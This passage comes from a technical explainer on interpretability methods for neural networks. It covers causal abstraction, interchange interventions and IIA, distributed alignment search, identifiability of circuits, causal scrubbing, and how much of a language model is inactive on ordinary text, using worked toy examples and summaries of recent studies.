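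The alignment pairs each Aᵢ with xᵢ, B₁ with the cell {h₁, h₂}, B₂ with {h₃, h₄} and C with y. The second hidden layer, k₁ to k₄, goes into the leftover cell, although every answer depends on it. The map for B₁ gives 1 if h₁ = h₂ and 0 otherwise, and the map for B₂ does the same with h₃ and h₄. The map for C gives 1 if y ≤ 0.

The test is an activation patch, which the literature on causal abstraction calls an interchange intervention. In that literature, the base is the input that the network processes, and the source is the input that supplies the patched values. The table shows the results of swapping h₃ and h₄ between the inputs (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 1), and of swapping B₂ between the matching runs of the algorithm.

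| Run | h₃, h₄ | y | Network's answer | B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0.01 | no | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) with the second pair's units from (1, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0.01 | no | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) with the second pair's units from (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 1 |

The first pair is mismatched throughout, so B₁ is always 0. Both swaps reverse the network's answer and the algorithm's answer. The network and the algorithm also agree for every other choice of base and source, because the output depends only on d₁ and d₂ and each swap replaces one of these with its value from the source.

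Geiger and colleagues also describe a larger version of the network, which compares three shapes instead of the digits 0 and 1. It has 81 possible inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source for one intermediate variable, and 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources for both variables. They supply code that checks the match. A language model has far too many possible prompts, even short ones, to be tested this exhaustively.

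### Silence as a value

In the second row of the table, h₃ and h₄ are both 0, which is how the network represents that the second pair matches. Each unit is 0 on 12 of the 16 possible inputs, and both are 0 on exactly the 8 inputs where x₃ = x₄.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give three conditions for a part of a system to represent something. The part must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the thing. The silent pair meets all three conditions. It is silent exactly when there is a match, swapping that silence changes the answer, and silencing the units on (1, 0, 1, 0) makes the network treat a mismatched pair as a match.

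Ablation therefore cannot simply remove these units. Zero ablation sets both to 0, which is the code for a match. Mean ablation over the 16 inputs sets each to 0.25, so d₂ becomes 0.5. The output is then 0.005 if the first pair matches and 0 if it doesn't, which are the correct answers for a mismatched second pair. Both methods are standard ways to delete the information about the second pair, but zero ablation replaces it with a match and mean ablation replaces it with a mismatch. This is a small case of what Li and Janson call spoofing.

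The inactivity of h₃ and h₄ has this role only because some inputs activate them. If a researcher studies only the eight inputs where the second pair matches, both units are always 0, so patching them replaces 0 with 0. A shorter algorithm, "answer yes if the first pair matches", then reproduces every result. Because the units never vary on these eight inputs, they carry no information. Their inactivity no longer represents "same", as it did across all 16 inputs, even though the weights have not changed.

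A zero activation is therefore no reason to leave a component out of an account. The test is whether the component's activation varies across the studied inputs. The same test applies to components with a constant nonzero activation, such as the one from the previous section whose activation is always 4.

### Measuring a partial match

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers need a score. The usual one is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

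IIA = E_i[1 if τ(Run(L_i)) and Run(H_ω(i)) have the same output, and 0 otherwise],

where E_i is the average over interchange interventions i drawn from a chosen distribution. In words, IIA is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. If the source is always the same as the base, the swaps change nothing and IIA is just the share of inputs on which the two agree. The equality network scores 1.

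IIA belongs to a family of measures that Geiger and colleagues call approximate transformation. Each measure needs a way to compare two states, a distribution over interventions, and a way to summarise the results. IIA compares only the outputs and takes the average. Someone worried about rare failures might use the worst case instead, because the average can be close to 1 even when the algorithm is badly wrong on a few inputs.

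An imperfect score also leaves it unclear which algorithm the network is running. Suppose a network solves the pairs task except on one input. The simple algorithm then doesn't match perfectly, while a more complicated algorithm that includes the exception would score 1. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that by their definition the network strictly implements the more complicated algorithm. But they suggest that the simple one may explain more, partly because it lets us describe the odd answer as a mistake, which it would not be if the network were just following the more complicated algorithm.

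### Variables spread over several neurons

In the equality network, B₂ has two units of its own. Training seldom produces anything so tidy, because networks tend to spread each variable over many neurons that also carry other variables. Geiger and colleagues give an example with two inputs p and q, each 0 or 1, and two neurons that hold them in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees:

u = 0.94p + 0.34q,  v = −0.34p + 0.94q.

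The output is 1 if p and q are both 1. The network checks this by computing 1.28u + 0.60v, which equals p + q, and testing whether the result is 2.

Suppose an experimenter wants to copy p alone from the source (1, 0) into the base (0, 1). In the algorithm, this makes both values 1, so the output should change from 0 to 1. In the network, copying u gives u = v = 0.94 and a sum of about 1.77, so the output stays at 0. Copying v also fails, giving a sum of about 0.23. Copying p works only if the experimenter rotates the two activations back by 20 degrees, replaces the coordinate for p, and rotates the result forward again. This gives u = 1.28 and v = 0.60, with a sum of 2 and an output of 1.

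In a trained network nobody knows the angle in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. If R is a rotation of a hidden layer and P is a matrix that keeps the coordinates assigned to one variable and sets the others to zero, the patched activations are

h_new = Rᵀ[(I − P)R h_base + P R h_source],

where I is the identity matrix and Rᵀ undoes the rotation. DAS leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts R by gradient descent until the outputs after such swaps agree with the algorithm's outputs as often as possible. The experimenter supplies the algorithm, so DAS looks for a given set of variables and does not propose new ones.

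According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, earlier researchers studying a network trained on the pairs task could not match groups of its neurons to the algorithm's variables until they rotated the activations of a hidden layer. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore say that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after some permitted change of coordinates. Deciding which changes to permit is hard, because without limits almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm.

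Rotation also reveals components that never vary even though every neuron does. In the earlier example, the activations a and b vary across the studied inputs but always equal each other, so the coordinate (a − b)/√2 is 0 on all of those inputs. Copying that coordinate from one studied input to another changes nothing, as with r.

### A component with only one value

The maps in an alignment need not translate every setting of a cell. Geiger and colleagues define a map only for settings that some input produces, and assign each one the value that the algorithm has on the corresponding input. The equality network needs this restriction. No input can make h₃ and h₄ both equal to 1, since x₃ cannot be both above and below x₄. If the map treated all equal activations as a match, it would translate this setting as a match too. Then, if an experimenter forced the setting while the first pair was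 mismatched, the algorithm would answer "no" while the network answered "yes".

Geiger, Harding and Icard state the restriction generally. Exact transformation can cover interventions that take a network outside its normal range, while constructive abstraction concerns values constrained by what the network does on its input space. Under this restriction, "y = x" is an exact abstraction of the two-unit network y = m + 10r on inputs from 0 to 5, with m and r both in the leftover cell. It does not describe the inside of the network, so it is only as informative as a test of behaviour. A more informative algorithm, with an intermediate variable M such that M = x and y = M, is also exact. An alignment may match M with m alone, leaving r in the leftover cell, or with m and r together. In the second case, the cell's settings (m, r) are (0, 0), (3, 0), (5, 0) and so on, and the map has no value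 for (3, 1).

In the standby network y = m + b, with b = ReLU(x − m), copying m from a source into a larger base turns b on, so the output is the base input instead of the source input. The table shows the share of whole-number base and source pairs on which each network agrees with the algorithm M = x, y = M.

| Network | Units matched with M | Inputs 0 to 5 | Inputs 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = m + 10r | m | 36 of 36 | 42 of 49 |
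| y = m + 10r | m and r | 36 of 36 | 42 of 49 |
| y = m + b | m | 21 of 36 | 28 of 49 |
| y = m + b | m and b | 36 of 36 | 49 of 49 |

Causal abstraction can therefore detect a standby component from the studied inputs alone, but only if the alignment separates it from the component it backs up instead of grouping the two together. No alignment can detect r on 0 to 5, because r depends only on x and swapping hidden values does not change that. When the range includes 6, the abstraction fails under both alignments, but IIA is still 0.86, which would look respectable in a study of a language model.

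Even if translations were allowed for settings that no input produces, the algorithm might still leave out r. An earlier definition by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern requires the map for each cell to cover every possible setting. The map π_M(m, r) = m + 10r meets this requirement for the cell {m, r}. Forcing r to 1 at x = 3 then counts as setting M to 13, and the network and the algorithm both give 13. The algorithm still doesn't include r, although the translation now contains r's outgoing weight. If r is in the leftover cell, no translated intervention acts on it.

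Geiger, Harding and Icard accept a definition of implementation that depends on the input space. But they do not think implementation is enough for a good explanation, because researchers see only a small sample of what a system does and usually want to know how it will behave on other inputs or after further training. They also raise the possibility that a variable exists only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it with a method such as DAS. By this standard, "y = x" correctly describes the two-unit network on 0 to 5 but is a poor explanation for someone who wants to know what it does on other inputs, such as 6.

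### Tests on systems with a known mechanism

It is hard to check on language models whether these measures catch wrong explanations, because nobody knows the right explanation. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, instead used ten simulated systems with accepted high-level explanations. These range from a gas of interacting particles, which the ideal gas law explains, to a transformer compiled from a short sorting program. They compared more than thirty metrics, including many based only on outputs or on what information a system contains, and found that the causal metrics were the most reliable.

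They also propose their own metric, the causal abstraction error (CAE), which is the average distance between the two sides of the equation for exact transformation over a random sample of interventions. Unlike IIA, CAE also tests the variables that the explanation leaves out. It overwrites them with random noise and counts any shift in the result as an error, because the explanation has no counterpart for this change.

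In six smaller experiments, Méloux and colleagues planted an error that does not show in the system's ordinary behaviour. The table shows which measures distinguished the wrong explanation from the right one over 100 runs.

| Planted error | IIA | CAE without the test of left-out variables | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A left-out variable scales the output when it is not zero | missed | missed | caught |
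| Two left-out variables form a backup path to the output | missed | missed | caught |
| An intermediate value is wrong, and a later step compensates | missed | caught | caught |
| The explanation has a link from m to y that does not exist | caught | caught | caught |
| The rule is wrong for a state that no input produces | caught | caught | caught |
| The explanation lacks a real link from m to y | missed | caught | caught |

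IIA's poor results depend partly on what counts as an error. In the third experiment, the system computes 2x, while the explanation has 3x and a later step that compensates. IIA compares only outputs, so it does not detect the difference. But the alignments of Geiger and colleagues would allow a map that multiplies by 1.5, which makes the explanation correct under a different labelling. The 3x is an error only if the researcher has fixed the labels beforehand.

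The last result is puzzling. In that system m = 2x + 1 and y = 1.5m + 0.5, while the wrong explanation computes y = 3x + 2 without using m. Copying m from a run at x = 2 into a run at x = 1 makes the system's output 8, while the explanation gives 5, so a standard interchange intervention should expose the error. IIA's success in the fifth experiment is also odd, because a swap between ordinary runs should never produce the state in question. Simulation noise or implementation details may be responsible, and neither result is much evidence about interchange interventions in general.

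The first two rows are more secure because IIA and the reduced version of CAE both miss these errors by not intervening on the variables that matter. Both cases closely resemble r. In the second, the output is m OR (a XOR b), where a and b are normally zero, so the extra path can change the output only when noise makes them differ. If the full CAE were applied to the two-unit network with r left out, it would overwrite r with noise. Setting r to 0.5 would shift the output by 5, so CAE would reject "y = x" even on inputs from 0 to 5, where "y = x" is an exact constructive abstraction.

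The fifth experiment shows the same disagreement. The intermediate variable can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, but the inputs produce only 0 and 2. The two explanations differ only at 1. Méloux and colleagues count one of them as wrong. Under the maps of Geiger and colleagues, the state 1 has no translation, so both explanations are correct.

The experiments cannot determine which verdict is better, because they were built on the assumption that hidden paths and unreachable states count. They do show that ruling out such paths requires intervening directly on the components the explanation leaves out, whether or not that is a fair test of those components. In most of the ten main systems, the test had no components to intervene on, because the explanation either covered each variable or declared it internal. Only one of those systems is a neural network.

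The other way to find a hidden mechanism is to test more inputs, and rarer mechanisms take more tests. Méloux and colleagues compiled transformers that sort sequences of 2 to 15 tokens and paired them with an explanation that fails only when the first token is the smallest. The number of random interventions needed to catch the error grew in proportion to sequence length, as expected, since the probability of failure falls from 1 in 2 for the shortest sequences to 1 in 15 for the longest. An explanation that fails on one input in a million would need about three million random tests for a 95% chance of at least one failure.

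## Whether the tests single out one mechanism

A wrong explanation is more likely to fail as tests are added, but several incompatible explanations may still pass them all. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value of it could fit the data. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks and calls the explanation of a behaviour identifiable if exactly one explanation meets the chosen criteria.

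*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a formal version. A researcher chooses a distribution of interventions q, a class of permitted explanations, and a measure D of the difference between two results. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = E_q[D(the network's result under q, the result e predicts under q)],

where E_q is the average over the interventions, which may include leaving the network alone. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one member of the class has the lowest error. IIA is 1 − L when the interventions are swaps and D is 0 for matching outputs and 1 otherwise.

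### Two routes to one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the problem with a tiny network. Two units, A and B, each copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is A OR B. A candidate circuit fixes any unit it leaves out at 0, even under interventions on that unit.

| Test | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
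| X = 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits match the network in ordinary runs. A preference for small circuits rules out {A, B} but gives no reason to choose between {A} and {B}, which are symmetric. The last two tests patch in activations from the run with X = 1, and only {A, B} passes both.

*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) calls a circuit necessary if removing it from the model removes the behaviour, and sufficient if it shows the behaviour alone or when added to some minimal subnetwork. Here {A} is sufficient but not necessary, and {A, B} is both. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

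More than one circuit can be both necessary and sufficient. In the two-unit network y = m + 10r on inputs from 0 to 5, {m} and {m, r} both meet these conditions. Completeness, which compares how the circuit and the full network behave when the same components are ablated in both, rejects {A} in the example above but doesn't separate {m} from {m, r}. A full check of completeness also requires testing every subset of the circuit. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have 2²⁶, or about 67 million, subsets, so *Interpretability in the Wild* had to test a sample.

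If some permitted explanation is exactly right, adding interventions can shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly but never enlarge it. For example, setting r to 1 would rule out {m}, although no patch from the studied inputs rules it out. Whether {m} and {m, r} tie therefore depends on which interventions are used.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues counted how many explanations fit a trained network, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if its two inputs differ. In this network they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate and kept every interpretation consistent with its activations, which gave an average of 536 interpretations per circuit and 45,543 in all. They also started from two candidate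 algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to neurons with an IIA of 1, including at least one for each algorithm.

The larger total partly reflects a weak test. For a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. Two of them agree on four of the five neurons. With inputs a and b, these are

p = NOT (a AND b),  q = NOT (a OR b),  u = (p implies q),  v = (p OR q).

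They disagree about the output neuron, which computes NOT u in one interpretation and (v AND NOT u) in the other.

| Input (a, b) | u | v | NOT u | v AND NOT u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The interpretations differ only when u and v are both 0, which no input produces. But an experimenter could produce this state by copying v from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1). The consistency test used only ordinary runs, so it couldn't distinguish the interpretations, though a simple patch might.

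The 159 matches are stronger evidence because they had to hold under interventions, but some of the algorithms that pass this test barely differ. Four of 56 candidate formulas fitted the second network, and two of those four are logically equivalent, use the same neurons, and differ only in whether a neuron's value stands for a statement or its negation. The ambiguity about location is harder to dismiss, because either of two first-layer neurons could carry (a OR b) equally well.

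As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches with algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, up to about four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

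Nobody can run such a search on a language model, so we don't know how well these numbers apply to one. Méloux and colleagues also point out that a researcher who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

### Any algorithm, given a flexible enough translation

The XOR searches assigned variables to neurons as they stood. Researchers often translate a layer's activations into new coordinates first, usually by a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the translation can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network, for interventions that use values from real inputs, under five assumptions:

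- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- From every layer onwards, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron per layer.
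- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues show that transformers almost surely satisfy the second assumption before training, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, because a language model's last layer may be unable to rank some tokens first, but they cite evidence that this is rare.

The pairs task from the previous section shows roughly why the theorem holds. The algorithm has a variable B₂ that is 1 if the second pair matches. Since each layer preserves the whole input, a translation can put B₂ in one coordinate and a record of the input in the others. Suppose a swap changes B₂ to 1 while the record still describes a mismatched second pair. No ordinary run produces that combination, so the translation can be built to map it back to any unused activations, including ones that make the network give the algorithm's answer.

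Sutter and colleagues then tested whether gradient descent could learn such translations. On the pairs task, linear translations matched the expected algorithm well in the early layers of a trained network but much less well in the third layer. Non-linear translations, built from small invertible networks, matched it almost perfectly in every layer. They also reached an IIA above 80% on networks with random weights. For one algorithm, which stores a copy of the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of translation, probably because the invertible networks were too small. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that Sutter and colleagues found the translations strikingly difficult to learn, but this is true only for that algorithm.

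The experiments on the indirect-object task used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task. Yet non-linear translations aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the match was perfect when the weights were random. An untrained model can't do the task, so the translation must supply much of the computation. Linear translations of the largest model came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

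Sutter and colleagues also trained a translation on one set of names and tested it on another, where IIA was low. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

### Rocks, programs and Chalmers's reply

Philosophers had worried about a similar result for decades. Geiger, Harding and Icard trace the worry to early theories on which a physical system runs a program if some mapping turns the system's successive states into the program's. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that such theories make implementation trivial. For example, if a program passes through states S, T and S, and a rock passes through three slightly different physical states, the rock counts as running the program because its first and third states can be mapped to S and its second to T.

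David Chalmers replied that implementation needs more structure. The computation's state must have several components, each realised by its own part of the system, and the causal relations among the parts must mirror those in the computation. The rock's mapping describes one sequence of whole states and doesn't show what would happen if one part were different.

Causal abstraction imposes the kind of requirement Chalmers wanted, because the network must respond correctly to interventions on each variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore regard the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger triviality argument. The theorem implies that nearly every network runs every algorithm for its task, even under this requirement.

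### Restricting the translations

Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to accept even unrestricted translations as a minimal notion of implementation, because such a translation allows someone to control the network in principle. But they think a good explanation must also predict what the network does beyond the cases studied, which may require a narrower class of translations, such as linear functions.

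They offer a test case of their own. The usual algorithm for the pairs task computes B₁ and B₂, one for each pair, and then compares them. A second circuit gives the same answers by a different route:

D₁ = [A₁ = A₂],  D₂ = [[A₁ = A₂] = [A₃ = A₄]],  C = D₂.

It computes the final answer, D₂, directly from the inputs. D₁ varies with the input, but no other component depends on it, so D₁ is causally unimportant on every input. Patching D₁ alone never changes the output, whereas patching B₁ changes the algorithm's answer for half of all pairs of inputs. Aligning D₁ with B₁ therefore gives an IIA of 50%.

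The translation B₁ = D₁, B₂ = [D₁ = D₂] raises it to 100%. Suppose both pairs match, so all four variables are 1, and an experimenter sets B₁ to 0 while keeping B₂ at 1. Translating back gives D₁ = 0 and D₂ = [0 = 1] = 0. The output changes to 0, as the algorithm predicts, but only because the translation also changed D₂. The comparison between B₁ and B₂ happens only in the experimenter's formula, not in the circuit.

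Allowing only linear translations rules this out, at least if the circuit outputs "yes" when D₂ is above some threshold. With a linear translation, D₂ after a swap is the sum of a number from the source, f₁ or f₀ depending on B₁, and a number from the base, g₁ or g₀ depending on B₂. To match the algorithm, f₁ + g₁ and f₀ + g₀ must be above the threshold, while f₁ + g₀ and f₀ + g₁ must not be. This is impossible because the first two sums have the same total as the last two.

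Testing generalisation is less conclusive. If D₂ is a table of answers for the 16 original inputs, the circuit has no answer for a new kind of object, such as arrows pointing up and down, and the algorithm wrongly predicts success. But if D₂ applies the same rule to any objects, the circuit handles arrows just as the algorithm predicts, and on this evidence we have no reason to reject the strange translation. Further training might expose the difference, because a new rule for comparing the second pair would change only B₂ in the algorithm but the whole rule for D₂ in the circuit.

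The experiment with new names supports judging translations by how they generalise. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear translations helped predict how a model would handle altered tasks, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency. But linear translations may miss real structure, since small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use non-linear codes. Restricting translations also does not resolve the ties in the XOR networks, which arose without any translation.

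### Random networks and unstated assumptions

A simple check for spurious explanations is to apply the same method to a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found apparently meaningful brain activity because the researchers deliberately made many comparisons without correcting for the number of comparisons.

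The proposed check compares the score on the trained network with scores on B randomised ones:

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

The study applied the check to probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes could tell positive from negative reviews in every layer of the language model BERT, but they did not do significantly better in any layer than probes on 100 randomised versions of the model. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better only in the middle layers. Probes for the location of places in a Pythia model passed the check in the final layers, so it doesn't reject every probe.

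Probes measure what information is present, not whether the network uses it, so these results don't directly count against activation patching. However, Sutter and colleagues' experiments with random networks are relevant to methods that intervene, and so is Méloux and colleagues' finding of several explanations for one logic gate in untrained networks. Even a perfect check of this kind would give no reason to choose {A} over {B}. For such cases, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits.

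Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined whether researchers state the assumptions an experiment needs to support one mechanism over others. For activation patching, they list three: the circuit covers every causal path, patching activates no dormant pathway, and the metric measures the right behaviour. They chose ten papers from several branches of the field, and a single coder searched the main texts. None had a section devoted to such assumptions; six discussed them partially and four did not state them. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else the claim required, and three more did so in part.

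Two people then independently coded 30 papers. The table shows how often they agreed and gives Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| What they coded | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Type of causal claim | 80% | 0.56 |
| Disclosure of assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Tests that could refute the claim | 77% | 0.52 |
| Use of a score in place of assumptions | 77% | 0.43 |

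Lin and Liu found that 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how disagreements were resolved. They also report that none of the 30 had a dedicated section, but the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so they could hardly have found one. The audit of ten main texts is better evidence on that point, although the sample was small and not random.

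## The view that inactive components can be left out

When {m} and {m, r} pass the same tests on inputs from 0 to 5, the simplest response is to choose {m}. On this view, an explanation is an answer to a question about a behaviour on a range of inputs, and a component that makes no difference on that range is not part of the answer. If the question is why the network outputs 3 when x is 3, then m = ReLU(x) and y = m are a complete answer. Someone who wants to know about x = 6 is asking a different question and would need to rerun the experiments on a wider range.

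The best argument for this view is that any account of r's function is a guess until some input activates r. On inputs 0 to 5, r's outgoing weight doesn't affect any output or patching result.

Leaving out inactive components also makes an explanation easier to check. Each extra component doubles the number of subsets that a full test of completeness has to cover, so adding ten inactive heads to the indirect-object circuit would multiply that number by 1,024.

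### Connections that exist only because space is short

Some inactive parts may serve no purpose. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study the virtual weights between a model's features. A virtual weight measures how strongly one feature directly affects another through the residual stream. Suppose one feature writes to the stream along a unit vector and another reads from it along a unit vector 80 degrees away. The virtual weight is then cos 80°, or about 0.17. A model with more features than residual stream dimensions can't avoid such overlaps. If the two features are never active together, the overlap does no harm, so there is no training pressure to remove it.

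Turner and colleagues call a connection between features an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Such weights can be large, and a reader could easily mistake them for part of a mechanism. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, many virtual weights went unused across millions of tokens because the features they connected never fired together. Anthropic's researchers suggested that these were interference but had no further evidence. The 2026 study therefore trained a one-layer transformer, small enough to examine weight by weight, and scored each weight on how much it affected the output and whether it helped. If researchers could identify interference weights accurately, they might be able to delete them, leaving a sparser model with only the circuits that training was meant to produce.

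This is a good reason not to treat every idle connection as a reserve mechanism. But if the right output at x = 6 is 16, r is not interference, even though its behaviour on inputs from 0 to 5 is indistinguishable from that of a useless leftover.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022 Lawrence Chan, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turned the idea that irrelevant parts can be ignored into a test called causal scrubbing. If a hypothesis treats some difference between inputs as irrelevant to a component, then swapping activations between those inputs should do no damage. The test makes all such swaps at once:

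1. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small graph of variables and matches each variable with a part of the network. Any part without a match counts as irrelevant.
2. For each studied input, the test gives every matched part the activation it has on another input, chosen at random from those where the hypothesis assigns the variable the same value.
3. It gives every irrelevant part the activation it has on a random studied input.
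4. It compares the average performance of this scrubbed network with that of the original.

The procedure starts at the output and works backwards, applying the same rules to whatever feeds each matched part, so a single scrubbed run can combine activations from many inputs. A common score is the share of performance that survives,

(L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original),

where L is the average loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are, and L_random is the loss when the model's outputs are shuffled among the inputs.

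The equality network from the section on causal abstraction is an example. On the input (1, 0, 1, 0), both pairs are mismatched. Under the hypothesis, h₁ and h₂ encode only whether the first pair matches, so the test may take their values from (0, 1, 1, 1), where the first pair is also mismatched. It may take h₃ and h₄ from (0, 0, 0, 1) for the same reason. All four activations change, but d₁ and d₂ are still 1, and the network still outputs "yes". Under a hypothesis that the second pair is irrelevant, the test would draw h₃ and h₄ from any input, and the network would be right only half the time.

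An interchange intervention usually changes a variable's value and checks that the output changes to match. Causal scrubbing keeps the value of every variable in the hypothesis and checks that the behaviour stays the same. This is a stricter test than running a circuit with everything else fixed at 0. In the network that computes A OR B from two copies of X, the circuit {B} always gives the right output if A is fixed at 0. But under causal scrubbing, A takes its value from a random input, so A is 1 half the time if X is equally likely to be 0 or 1. When X is 0, the output is therefore wrong half the time, and the hypothesis that A is irrelevant fails.

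The test cannot do this for a component that never varies. The table shows the result for a hypothesis in which one component is irrelevant and the rest of the network is described correctly. The studied inputs are whole numbers.

| Component called irrelevant | Studied inputs | Value after resampling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| r in y = m + 10r | 0 to 5 | 0 | passes |
| b in y = m + b | 0 to 5 | 0 | passes |
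| A component whose activation is always 4 | 0 to 5 | 4 | passes |
| r in y = m + 10r | 0 to 6 | 0 or 1 | wrong for 12 of 49 pairs of inputs |

The standby unit b passes because the test takes b's value from an unmodified run on another input, in which m is working and b is inactive. The completeness test detects b because it removes m.

Passing therefore means that variation in a component's activation doesn't matter on the studied inputs, so a component that never varies always passes. The network may still need that component. If later layers depend on the constant 4, an accurate account can drop the component as a variable but must still include the value somewhere.

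The hypothesis that includes r passes just as easily, so the reason to prefer {m} is still that it is shorter.

### How much of a network is idle on ordinary text

How much researchers can leave out under this view depends on how they define "inactive". In 2023, Voita and colleagues used the strictest definition, counting only the OPT neurons that never fired. These made up over 70% of some layers in the largest model. Removing them does not change the model's output on the tokens tested.

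Attention heads need a looser definition of "inactive". The softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing. Many heads instead put nearly all their attention on the first token and copy almost nothing from it, which leaves their output close to zero. In 2024 Tianyu Guo, Druv Pai and colleagues described "active-dormant" heads, which do this on some kinds of text and not on others. One head in Llama 2 7B was active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia articles. Setting its output to zero raised the loss on code but made little difference on Wikipedia. A researcher who had studied only Wikipedia could correctly leave the head out of an account of how the model handles Wikipedia, but would be wrong to conclude that the head is useless.

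In 2025, Pedro Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring a head's inactivity, some based on where the head attends and others on the size of its output. They then set the outputs of the low-scoring heads to zero. On average, they could do this to more than 12% of heads in particular contexts while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, within 1% of the original. The scores based on output size worked more consistently across model families. Looking only for attention to the first token missed many inactive heads, which makes sense because a head can spread its attention widely and still write almost nothing to the residual stream. However, accuracy can miss some effects of removing heads, because a model can become much less sure of an answer and still choose it.

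### Removing weak activations

In models with smooth activation functions, few neurons are ever exactly zero, so leaving out inactive neurons means leaving out nearly inactive ones too. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested how this affects the loss of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model whose layers each contain many small MLPs called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them, and one shared expert processes every token. For each token and layer, the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. They also found that most of a neuron's influence comes from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

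Suppose the original loss was 2 in natural-log units. A rise of 2.9% takes it to 2.058, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 6%. That is a small change if the rise is spread evenly across tokens. But if 1% of tokens accounted for the whole rise, the loss on each of them would go up by 5.8, and the correct token would become about 330 times less likely.

The harm does seem to have been uneven, because reasoning needed a separate repair, which Tigges and colleagues made with "double-negative" activations. A neuron in this model multiplies two numbers, SiLU(gate) and up, and the term presumably refers to cases where both are negative and the product is positive. With a gate of −1 and an up value of −2, the activation is about −0.27 × −2 = 0.54. SiLU never goes below about −0.28, so these activations are usually weak and a cut based on strength would tend to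 remove them. If that is what happened, some weakly active neurons contributed to reasoning, and weak activation is only a rough sign that a neuron can be left out.

The result supports the claim that an account of one prediction can usually leave out most neurons. It doesn't identify a fixed 92.2% of neurons that could be deleted permanently, because the neurons were chosen separately for each token.

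Even that account may be very long. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the model families without mixture-of-experts layers, larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Model sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
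|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
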